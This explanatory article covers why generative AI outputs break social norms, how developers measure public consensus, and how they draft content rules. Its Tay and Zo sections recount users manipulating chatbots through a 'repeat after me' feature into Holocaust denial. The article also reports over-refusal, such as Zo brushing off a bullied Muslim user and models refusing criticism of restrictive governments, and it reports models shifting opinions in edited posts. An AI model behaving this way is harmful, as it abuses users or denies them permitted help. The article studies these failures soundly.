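# Generative AI outputs that conflict with social consensus, and what engineers can do about them

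## What it means for an AI output to break a social norm

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. People use them to draft letters, look things up, illustrate stories and edit photographs. Sometimes they produce something that most people in a society would condemn if a person had made it, such as a denial of the Holocaust or a nude picture of a classmate who never agreed to one.

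A social norm is a shared expectation about what people may say, show or do, enforced mainly by disapproval. Social consensus is broad agreement on a norm across the groups in a society. Consensus comes in degrees. For example, more people would object to jokes about the dead at a funeral than to swearing in the street. Disapproval restrains people because they mind it, but a program does not, so any restraint in its output has to come from the people who build and run it.

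### How developers build and run a generative model

A generative AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turns an input into an output. Developers produce these numbers by training the model rather than writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of this training.

Developers first collect a huge number of examples from across the internet and clean them, which includes deleting duplicates and some harmful material. They then pretrain the model on these examples. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word slightly more likely. Pretraining repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of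 thousands of specialised chips. Image models similarly learn to reproduce pictures that fit their captions. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text roughly as similar text usually continues.

Post-training turns the base model into one that answers people. Developers train it further on examples of good replies. They also have people judge its replies, then adjust its weights to make the preferred ones more likely. They then build the model into a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface and web access.

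The operator (the company that runs the product) places a system prompt before the user's request. The system prompt contains standing instructions, such as "You are a helper for a bank's customers; keep to banking." The model receives both together and generates an output, which may be a refusal, a reply that declines the request. Many systems also have filters, separate programs that score the request or the finished output, for instance by estimating the probability that the text is abusive, and block it if the score passes a threshold.

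### Why predicting text does not make a model follow norms

Pretraining reduces −log p(next word | preceding words) for each word in the training data. This formula has no term for whether anybody would approve of the word. If people on a web forum answer a certain kind of remark with abuse, then abuse is the correct prediction, and a model that produces it has learned its task well.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often language models produce toxic text. The study gave five early models, including GPT-3, the first halves of sentences from web pages and had each model complete every sentence 25 times. An automatic scorer rated the completions for toxicity, which it defines as rude or disrespectful language likely to drive people out of a discussion. Depending on the model, between 44% and 60% of harmless openings led to at least one toxic completion.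 A model set to write in the style of Wikipedia had the lowest rate. Some of the harmless openings that led to toxic completions from all five models contained only an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". The study also found a good deal of abusive material in the web text used to train GPT-2.

Base models still produce toxic text, and post-training makes them do so less often. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared small open models before and after post-training, using a measure of how often a model produces toxic text, called "toxicity probability". For the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it was 98.75% on toxic prompts and 20.33% on harmless ones. For the post-trained version, it was 62.79% and 2.58%, so toxic output became rare on harmless prompts but remained more likely than not on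 toxic ones. In a stress test in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), four small post-trained models also gave toxic replies to between 34% and 40% of prompts from a collection built to provoke them. These small models were tested without further safeguards, so the percentages do not carry over to large commercial systems that have several.

A lack of information about social norms probably doesn't explain why AI outputs break them. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, asked 555 Americans to rate, from 0 to 9, how appropriate 37 behaviours were in 15 situations, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They then asked models to estimate the average rating for each combination. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than those of any participant, and three later models beat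 at least 96% of participants. But the models were answering a direct question about what people think. The experiment did not test what they write when the prompt doesn't mention norms, and a model that can estimate how inappropriate people find cursing in church can still produce text that breaks that norm.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value judgements, which somebody has to make even when a model is more capable. In mathematics, by contrast, success is objective, so intelligence can often stand in for detailed rules.

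### Law, consensus, policy and offence

People who complain that an AI output is unacceptable may mean that it is illegal, that most people condemn it, that it breaks the company's policy (the written rules on what a system may and may not produce), or that it offends them and people like them. The four often coincide. Each pair can also come apart:

- The law can restrict what a culture accepts. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, gives the case of sexual content, which some cultures do not regard as unsafe to generate although local laws may still apply to it.
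- A company can forbid what the law allows. Insulting a customer is lawful in most places, yet the Model Spec, OpenAI's public policy for its models, has included a default rule against abuse. As OpenAI explained in March 2026, a user can lift that rule by asking for a "roast".
- A company can allow what offends some people. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI counts a plain, useful plan as correct and a reply that opens with ethical objections as a violation. The principle behind this, in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, is that no idea is off limits for discussion in itself, so long as the model is not causing significant harm.
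- A company can forbid what the public does not condemn. Microsoft confirmed that XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, filters certain topics, but would not clarify whether these included politically sensitive ones, as Lui (2016), in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*, reported. If they did, the filter may well have stopped conversations that few of its users would have thought wrong.
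- An output can be unlawful and offend almost nobody. A chatbot that prints out a recent novel in full may infringe copyright, and most readers would be pleased to have the book.
- Some people can take offence where there is no consensus. The Americans in the study by Strimling and colleagues gave kissing at the movies an average of 4.57 out of 9. A story with such a scene would bother some readers, but it breaks no norm that the society broadly shares.

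The last example also shows how easy it is to misread an average. An average near the middle may mean that half the public objects strongly and half doesn't object at all, or that nearly everyone objects mildly. These are very different situations for a company writing a policy.

Law, consensus, offence and company policy call for different evidence. A lawyer can check an output against a statute, and a survey can estimate consensus. Complaints are good evidence of offence but poor evidence of consensus, because a small group can send many of them. Policy is set out in the company's most recent written version, which can change quickly. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists revisions to OpenAI's Model Spec on 18 August and 29 October 2026.

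A case can be hard for an engineer even when there is agreement on all four counts. A non-consensual intimate image is a nude or sexual picture of a real person, genuine or generated, that was made or shared without that person's consent. Few outputs are more widely condemned. But a picture does not show whether the person in it consented, and Solaiman notes that technical filters may be unable to tell consensual content from non-consensual.

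### Failures on request, unasked, and in the correction

Often a system fails by doing what a user should not have asked for. OpenAI (2025) lists harm caused simply by following instructions among the risks in its policy. For example, users got the chatbot Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real people. In other cases, the output offends even though the user asked for nothing improper. Microsoft's chatbot Tay failed in both ways within a day.

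Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), its developers had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the program. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce was already serving some 40 million people in China without any comparable scandal. But within 24 hours of Tay's launch, a coordinated attack by a group of users exploited a weakness that Microsoft had missed, and the company took Tay offline.

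Part of the trouble was a crude feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed after "repeat after me" (Walker, 2016, *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*). Many of the worst of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets were copied this way, according to a news report carried by Zeus News. The tweets Ingram (2016) described included a denial of the Holocaust and insults aimed at a prominent female game developer.

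The same news report has an example of the other failure. In the middle of an ordinary chat, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism", an answer The Next Web also quoted. Nobody had told Tay to mention Hitler. In its apology, Microsoft focused on the attack, which does not obviously explain this answer. A likelier cause is that Tay learned from its conversations, many of which were vile.

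The public quickly condemned Tay, but the law played little part. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) says the question of blame "probably does not matter all that much from a legal perspective".

Nine months after Tay, Microsoft released Zo, a chatbot that would not discuss politics. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that Zo turned away questions about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton and would not talk about Brexit or Black Lives Matter. The safeguard itself gave offence in a test described in Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. The reporter typed "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", and one of Zo's replies was "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion". Google's Gemini ran into a related problem in 2024 with its pictures of historical figures.

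Zo's avoidance of religion was also unreliable. Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* recounts that other reporters got it to call the Qur'an "very violent". Zo most likely reacted to particular words rather than to what people meant, so a harmless sentence containing the word "Muslim" set off the safeguard while a differently worded exchange did not.

Engineers call it under-blocking when a system lets through what its policy forbids, as Zo clearly did with its remark about the Qur'an, and over-blocking when a system stops or refuses what its policy allows. Whether the reply about bullying counts as over-blocking depends on Microsoft's policy. If the policy was to avoid religion altogether, Zo followed a bad policy, but if it was only to avoid insulting believers, Zo misapplied it. Both errors are defined relative to the policy, so a system could make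 neither and still enforce rules that most people reject.

### Where engineers can intervene

An engineer who wants to prevent such outputs can act at several points, roughly in the order in which a system comes into being:

1. Before training, the developer can find out what people agree on, through surveys for instance, and write it down as a policy.
2. While collecting data, the developer can remove material that the model should not learn to reproduce.
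3. In post-training, the developer can reward refusals or better answers to requests that the policy covers.
4. In the system prompt, the operator can add instructions that apply to every request.
5. When a request arrives, a filter can block it before the model produces anything.
6. When an output is ready, a filter can block it before the user sees it.
7. In the design of the product, the operator can limit features such as editing photographs of real people, and can attach a provenance mark, a watermark or signed record showing that AI made or altered the content.
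8. After release, the operator can monitor use and complaints and correct any of the earlier steps.

An operator can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, while a new round of pretraining takes weeks or months, so a company facing a scandal will be tempted to change the prompt or the filter even if the fault lies elsewhere. Developers increasingly combine safeguards at several stages so that one failure does less damage, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

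Much of this depends on the developer or operator keeping control of the model. Some developers publish the weights, and whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to use a system prompt, a filter or monitoring. Only the effects of the training data and post-training remain in the copy. Even a model trained to refuse will comply with some requests it should refuse, and further training can undo the refusals, as Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024) warn in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*.

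## Finding out what people agree on

A developer's estimate of social consensus depends heavily on whom it asks and how it adds up their replies.

### Surveys of people and of models

The most familiar method is an opinion survey, such as the one Strimling and colleagues ran on everyday behaviour. Researchers also put survey questions to a model as if it were a respondent. The 2023 benchmark OpinionQA takes its questions from US public opinion surveys and compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of answers from political groups ranging from "very conservative" to "very liberal".

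A model may score low on this benchmark simply because it declines to give opinions. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran it on two models, and one was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group than the other. They think this was because it declined to answer more often, which made its responses unlike any group's. Training for a higher score might therefore just produce a model that volunteers more political opinions. Surveys also measure people's own views on topics like gun control, which may be quite different from what they want a chatbot to say.

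### What disagreement between annotators means

Developers therefore also ask people about specific outputs. Annotators label examples as acceptable or not. A common practice is to give each example to a few annotators and keep the majority label. Researchers often check the reliability of such labels with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For yes-or-no labels, observed disagreement is how often two labels on the same example differ. Disagreement expected by chance is how often they would differ if somebody shuffled all the labels among the examples. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the annotators agreed no more than shuffled labels would.

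The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a very high α, 0.964. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Two of its reviewers separately judged whether each of 390 model replies was a refusal. About half the replies were refusals, so shuffled labels would have differed about half the time, and with an α of 0.964 the reviewers must have disagreed on roughly seven replies. But whether a model refused is close to a question of fact, and people would agree much less on whether it should have refused.

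A low α can mean that the instructions were vague or the annotators careless, in which case better instructions will raise it. It can also mean that the annotators understood the task but hold different norms.

Suppose that 80% of people belong to group A and 20% to group B, and that 10% of group A and 90% of group B object to an output. Then 26% of all people object (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26), so a majority vote would label the output acceptable even though nearly everyone in group B objects. A developer with only three annotators per example may not notice the problem, because about half of randomly drawn panels of three (0.8³, or 51%) have no member of group B.

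A researcher can use α to detect a split like this if they know which group each annotator belongs to. Suppose half the examples in a dataset divide people as above, and the other half offend 90% of group A and 10% of group B. Half of all labels are then objections, so chance disagreement is 0.5. Two random annotators differ on an example with a probability of 2 × 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.385, which gives an α of 0.23 and looks like poor labelling. But two annotators from the same group differ with a probability of only 0.18, so α within each group is 0.64.

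This is a good reason to record who the annotators are, as two older datasets do. For DICES (2023), Google researchers had dozens of people rate the safety of each chatbot conversation, and recorded the raters' age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM (2024), by Kirk and colleagues, links the preferences of 1,500 people born in 75 countries to their answers to a questionnaire about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a model.

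Such records only help if the right people took part. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset of values from several countries, criticises PRISM for lacking diversity in values and leaning strongly towards Western countries.

Annotators can choose only from the answers they are shown. A model that generates several answers to one question tends to produce near-copies, so a preference between them reveals little about values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) addresses this by generating candidate answers that are designed to differ. In the resulting dataset, Community Alignment, 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, including Hindi and Portuguese. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same prompt.

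The two newer datasets are large enough to study single countries. *PLURAL* has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. Community Alignment has 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil, even counting only prompts that annotators wrote themselves. But one annotator can supply many rows, so these figures do not show how much of either country's population the data represents.

### Asking the public to draft rules

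When annotators judge outputs, somebody else has to infer a rule from their judgements. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project tried asking the public for the rules directly.

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a pilot. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands that training could not meet, such as requiring the AI to report illegal activity.

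Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. Each statement s received a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated probability of agreement in every group g:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s)

In the example of groups A and B, suppose that everyone who doesn't object would vote for the statement "The AI may produce this output". Its score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The opposite statement, that the AI must not produce it, scores 0.1 × 0.9, also 0.09. The organisers' cut-off was 0.723, so neither statement would become a rule. The method detects a split that isn't visible in a majority label, but the developer still doesn't know whether to allow the output.

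Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off only so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. The cut-off is also harder to reach when there are more groups. If 85% of people in each of two groups agree with a statement, it scores 0.72 and narrowly misses the cut-off. With four groups and the same support in each, it scores 0.52.

Most statements were not divisive, with a median score of 0.70. Huang and colleagues reworded the winning statements as instructions of the form "Choose the response that...". They then trained two models that differed only in their "constitution", the list of written principles used in training. One used the public's list and the other used Anthropic's.

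About half the ideas appeared in both lists. The public's list put more stress on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on that list showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. It also answered some questions that the other model refused. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists hold that it was real.

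These results suggest that public drafting is workable. They don't show that the model follows the public's principles, because Huang and colleagues didn't directly measure whether either model followed its list. They also didn't ask participants what to do when two principles conflict, as they do in many hard cases.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. This is slightly unfair, because the scoring method lets either opinion group block a statement. But the objection does apply to minorities too small to form their own group. If 5% of the participants in each group reject a statement and everyone else accepts it, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and becomes a rule.

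### Asking people to rank answers

In 2025, OpenAI tested an existing policy against the public's preferences (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choice. About a third lived in the US, and all had to be able to read English.

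A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the policy, the Model Spec. OpenAI compared the model's rankings with those of the participants, who had not been asked to read the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the policy. OpenAI admits that a different model might interpret the policy differently, and that the one it used had already been trained on human preference data. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and a different set could have produced a different figure.

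OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreement. In one approach, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the participants' comments and proposed changes. The researcher noticed that people wanted a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but no researcher could read comments from a million people. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, so it does not know whether they would have approved.

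*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the same study, also published around 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. Participants rated criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"), and could add their own. One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to know how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants favoured both "State a clear moral objection" and "Maintain a neutral, non-judgmental tone", though an answer can hardly do both.

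The full dataset keeps such conflicts, while a shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For the manager's question, the shorter version omits the moral objection and the neutral tone but includes a criterion about challenging sexist stereotypes. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the group's dominant views.

They also tested whether the criteria predict what people prefer. In a second study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs. Individuals disagree, so no single score can match them all. A developer who reports only the 75% will make the consensus look stronger than it is.

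### Who should decide

Someone still has to turn these measurements into a policy, and people disagree about who that should be.

At present, companies mostly decide how their own models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that publishing its rules lets outsiders criticise them, and that the company can revise them as it learns from use. Companies also know their systems best and can act within days, but nobody elected them. Mitra and colleagues add that concentrating control in a few firms exposes them to pressure from autocratic governments, even if the firms themselves behave responsibly.

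Legislatures have a mandate and can bind every company at once, but one model serves many countries, and *LLM Civic Discourse Convening* points out that countries vary greatly in the speech they permit. Governments also have their own political interests in what models write. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a proposed policy statement from the US Federal Trade Commission against AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. To apply such a rule, someone must define an undistorted answer, and some researchers reject neutrality as a goal for models altogether.

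Public panels are meant to supply legitimacy that companies lack. Huang and colleagues cite an argument by the philosopher Iason Gabriel that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure. This is a good argument for panels, but so far companies have organised them and made the final decisions, so the panels have only been advisory. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), many participants in OpenAI's study wanted the model to write more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI deferred the erotica and declined the political content, for the fair reason that people who rank single answers are not asked to consider what happens if someone orders a million personalised political messages.

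The remaining option is to let each user decide, within limits. OpenAI committed to customisable behaviour with guardrails in February 2025, and has since said that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone. This works well where only the user sees the output. For example, one person can allow swearing and another can turn it off. It does not help a classmate shown in a fake nude picture, who never chose the settings. Somebody also has to set the limits, which matter more than users' settings when outputs affect third parties.

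The four options can be combined, and to some extent already are. The law sets limits, a company writes its policy within them, a panel informs the defaults and the user adjusts them. Panels seem most useful for defaults such as tone and balance, where a company has no special knowledge and a mistake is easy to reverse. They are less useful for risks that only appear at scale, unless the organisers explain those risks and give panel members time to think about them.

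### When the consensus is wrong or imposed

The main objection is that a consensus can be wrong. Most Americans once disapproved of marriage between people of different races. A careful survey with a large sample would have measured that consensus accurately, but it would still have been unjust.

A state can also impose a consensus, or the appearance of one. If criticising the king is a crime, few people will say in a survey that they want a chatbot to do it. A developer who took their answers at face value would include the same ban in its policy.

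Some models already behave as if this had happened. On 16 July 2026, the Associated Press reported in *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* that major models were reluctant to criticise restrictive leaders. The story was based on the study for which the Oversight Board labelled refusals.

In March 2026 the Board put seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two requests asked for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for an opinion, and two for satire or arguments involving violence. The targets were leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board wrote in English from an Australian internet address and switched off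 the cloud providers' extra filters. It repeated each request five times and obtained 13,524 responses.

| Type of request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion on a government or leader | 41% | 41% |
| Satire or argument involving violence | 94% | 92% |

A statistical model that accounted for differences between the AI models, places and targets estimated that the odds of refusing to criticize were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1). The direction of the difference is much more certain than its size. The AI models were no more likely to refuse to give an opinion on these places, so general caution about them does not explain the difference.

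The pattern is clearest in the flyers. Claude Sonnet 4 produced one in all five attempts each for Donald Trump and King Charles III. It refused all five times each for Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. In some refusals, it cited a rule against such material about any political leader, although it had produced the flyers for Trump.

The Board could not determine the cause, and its evidence does not point to the laws alone. Taiwan has robust protections for free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Perhaps the models learned from their training text that Taiwan is a delicate subject, or learned it from post-training that made them more likely to avoid controversy.

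The Board concludes that models might refuse to help people in Brisbane protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. Its test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the flyer prompt placed the protest in the country concerned. A model might reasonably treat a flyer for a protest in Bangkok as dangerous to the person asking. The limerick prompt mentioned no protest, and models generally refused it less often. A follow-up test that placed the protest in Australia would help to separate concern for the user's safety from deference to the government.

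The evidence is better on how state control can reach a model through its training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public training dataset for material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, 2026). They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

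They then continued the pretraining of an open model, Llama 2 13B, on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. This experiment shows cause and effect for that model, but the evidence for commercial models is indirect. For questions about China's leaders or institutions, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

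Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School, told the Associated Press that developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. Developers should likewise ask whether survey respondents were free to answer differently before counting their answers as evidence of consensus.

Human rights law offers a standard that does not depend on consensus. The Oversight Board relies on it to argue that models should help with political criticism regardless of local law. This standard works for protest flyers because the right to criticise a government is well established, but it gives much less guidance on whether a chatbot should joke about the dead. Engineers could sensibly use rights to rule out some norms, however popular, and use measured consensus to choose among the rest.

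### When models shift the opinions being measured

Relying on surveys also assumes that public opinion exists independently of the models, which may be less and less true. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the original meaning. Classifiers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models tended to shift the opinion in a consistent direction. When asked to improve posts, for example, Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them towards "against".

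A small shift in one post hardly matters, but it can grow as people influence one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this with an equation for how person i's opinion x changes at each step:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W_ij y_j(t)

Here λ_i is the person's stubbornness, the weight they give to their original opinion. W_ij is the influence of contact j, and y_j is the opinion that j's post expresses after the AI edits it. In the simplest version, the edit keeps a share m of the writer's opinion x and replaces the rest with a fixed opinion ν, so y = mx + (1 − m)ν.

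If everyone is equally stubborn and both gives and receives the same total influence, the final shift in average opinion equals the average shift from a single edit multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

For example, the average opinion might be 0.5, with a stubbornness of 0.3 and edits that give 90% weight to the writer's opinion and 10% to an opinion of 0.8. A single edit moves the average by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03. The multiplier on this shift is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9, so the average ends up near 0.56. The effect compounds because readers shift slightly towards the edited posts, then write new posts that reflect their changed opinions, and the AI edits those too.

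In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. Although the biased edits were measured, the change in collective opinion was simulated by assuming that these users put everything they write through the model, which few real people do.

A platform's instructions can also influence which side a model favors. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which Grok adds context to users' posts, and applied it to 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported the post's position in 35% of its statements about pro-choice posts and in more than half of its statements about pro-life posts. The difference came mainly from one line in X's instructions, which asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the bias was no longer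 statistically significant.

If such effects occur in real populations, a company that surveys its users may partly be measuring the influence of its own system prompt. It could check for this by giving a new feature to a random half of its users first, and running the same survey on both halves before and after.

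## Writing a norm down as a rule a model can follow

Suppose a developer's surveys show that most people object to demeaning content about religious groups. "No demeaning content about a religious group" sums up that norm fairly, but two engineers could easily disagree about whether it rules out a sketch about greedy bishops, a history lesson that quotes a Nazi leaflet, or an essay on violence in scripture.

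The one-line norm fails OpenAI's useful test for a rule. One reader should be able to answer a realistic prompt in a way that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule, apart from some judgement calls at the margins.

### Turning the norm into a policy

The drafter first decides what kind of output the rule covers. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists "demeaning social groups" as a harm and includes offensive language in it. That category helps people spot problems but is too broad for a rule, because almost any criticism of a religion offends somebody. The playbook also lists "erasing social groups" as a harm, so a developer who banned the whole subject of religion would cause that harm instead. A better category is attacks on people for their religion.

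The terms then need definitions. "Religious group" could mean the people who share a religion, or also their institutions, leaders and beliefs. Here it should mean only the people, including atheists and those who have left a religion. Content is demeaning if it presents these people as less than human, inferior or deserving of mistreatment because of their religion, or uses a slur for them. These definitions permit the sketch about the bishops, because it mocks how some leaders behave. They also permit Zo's remark that the Qur'an was "very violent", because it was about a book. A company might still want a separate rule against chatbots volunteering opinions on scripture.

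OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar rule, which bans hateful content about "protected groups" defined by characteristics such as race, religion and disability. The choice of groups affects which requests the model should follow. If a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, the model should leave the exclusion out, but if the user wants to exclude parents, it should write the advertisement as requested.

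The rule then needs exceptions. A journalist has to report what a politician said about Muslims, and a teacher may want to show pupils real propaganda. Novelists need bigoted characters, and a psychiatrist may need a translation of a patient's abusive letter. But a model cannot check who is asking, so exceptions work better if they depend on the output's content rather than the user's stated purpose.

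One of OpenAI's examples of how to handle quotation is a request for propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", and for an explanation of why this is harmful. A good answer labels the quotation as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. An answer that gives the same quotation and adds only that it was a common slogan in the 1930s is a violation. A recruitment pamphlet for ISIS is also a violation, even if the model first rejects the group's views.

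OpenAI's hate rule makes an exception for "critical, analytical, or otherwise educational contexts". It doesn't mention artistic contexts, although the company's rule on erotica and gore does. A drafter who wants to protect satire and fiction should therefore name them in the exception.

Severity levels let engineers treat some mistakes as worse than others. For this policy they might look like this:

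| Level | Content | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Calls for violence against members of a religion, or compares them to vermin | Only quotes it, with its source and a critical explanation |
| 2 | Uses slurs or presents members as inferior | Also lets fictional characters voice it, if the work does not endorse it |
| 1 | Jokes about members' habits | Writes it on request, but does not volunteer it |
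| 0 | Criticises or mocks beliefs, texts, leaders or institutions | Writes it |

An engineer could accept a lot of over-blocking at level 3 but very little at level 0. Severity is separate from who may change a rule. OpenAI gives each rule one of five levels of authority. Its ban on hateful content is at the highest level, "root", so neither operators nor users can lift it. Its rule against abusing individuals is at the "user" level, so a user can ask for a roast.

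Borderline examples show where the limits are. OpenAI usually pairs an acceptable answer with a violation, keeps the number of examples small and leaves out details that would distract from the main conflict. For the religious policy, the pairs might be:

- **Satire:** A sketch in which a bishop sells forgiveness through a phone app is acceptable. A sketch whose only point is that Catholics are an inferior sort of people is not.
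- **Quotation:** A Nazi leaflet with its source and an explanation is acceptable. A page of its slogans laid out for printing is not.
- **Scholarship:** An essay arguing that a scripture condones violence is acceptable, even if believers dislike it. An essay that goes on to conclude that believers deserve fewer rights is not.

Several annotators then apply the draft separately to a few hundred outputs and note which clause decided each case. When two annotators disagree about an output, their notes help to tell unclear wording from a real difference in norms. If they relied on different clauses, the draft is probably ambiguous and needs a rewrite. If they relied on the same clause and understood it the same way, somebody has to choose between their norms.

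For example, a user who mentions being Muslim might ask for a comedy routine that uses a slur for Muslims. One annotator accepts it because comedians often mock their own communities, and another rejects it because of the slur. The draft doesn't mention the user's religion. The developer could decide that the user's religion makes no difference at level 2, because anyone can claim to belong to a group. This would block some routines that an audience would accept from a Muslim comedian. The annotators should then test the new wording on fresh outputs, because the developer wrote it in response to the old ones.

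OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. Because a company's staff are not a representative sample of the public, their agreement is better evidence that a rule is clear than that society supports it.

After a few rounds, the rule might read:

> Do not write content that presents people as less than human, inferior or deserving of mistreatment because of their religion or lack of one, or that uses slurs for them. Criticism and mockery of beliefs, texts, leaders and institutions are acceptable. So are demeaning quotations, if the answer names the source and explains critically what is demeaning about them. Characters in fiction and satire may use slurs or express contempt if the work does not endorse them, but may not call for violence. The user's own religion does not change these limits.

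Some cases will remain difficult, such as a researcher who wants fifty new insults about Hindus to test a filter. OpenAI allows depictions of hateful content in analytical contexts, but also tells the model not to supply new disallowed material even for research that seems legitimate. Both instructions are at root level, and the model should default to inaction when root-level principles conflict. It would therefore probably refuse, and the gap in the drafting would cause over-blocking. The researcher would do better to paste in real abusive posts, because OpenAI lets models translate, summarise or classify sensitive text that the user supplies, on the grounds that the user already has it.

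### Detailed rules and general principles

OpenAI writes many specific rules, while Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes factors and priorities for Claude to weigh, an approach Anthropic compares to trusting an experienced professional instead of handing them a rigid checklist. The constitution also sets some absolute bans, called "hard constraints", on especially high-stakes behaviour.

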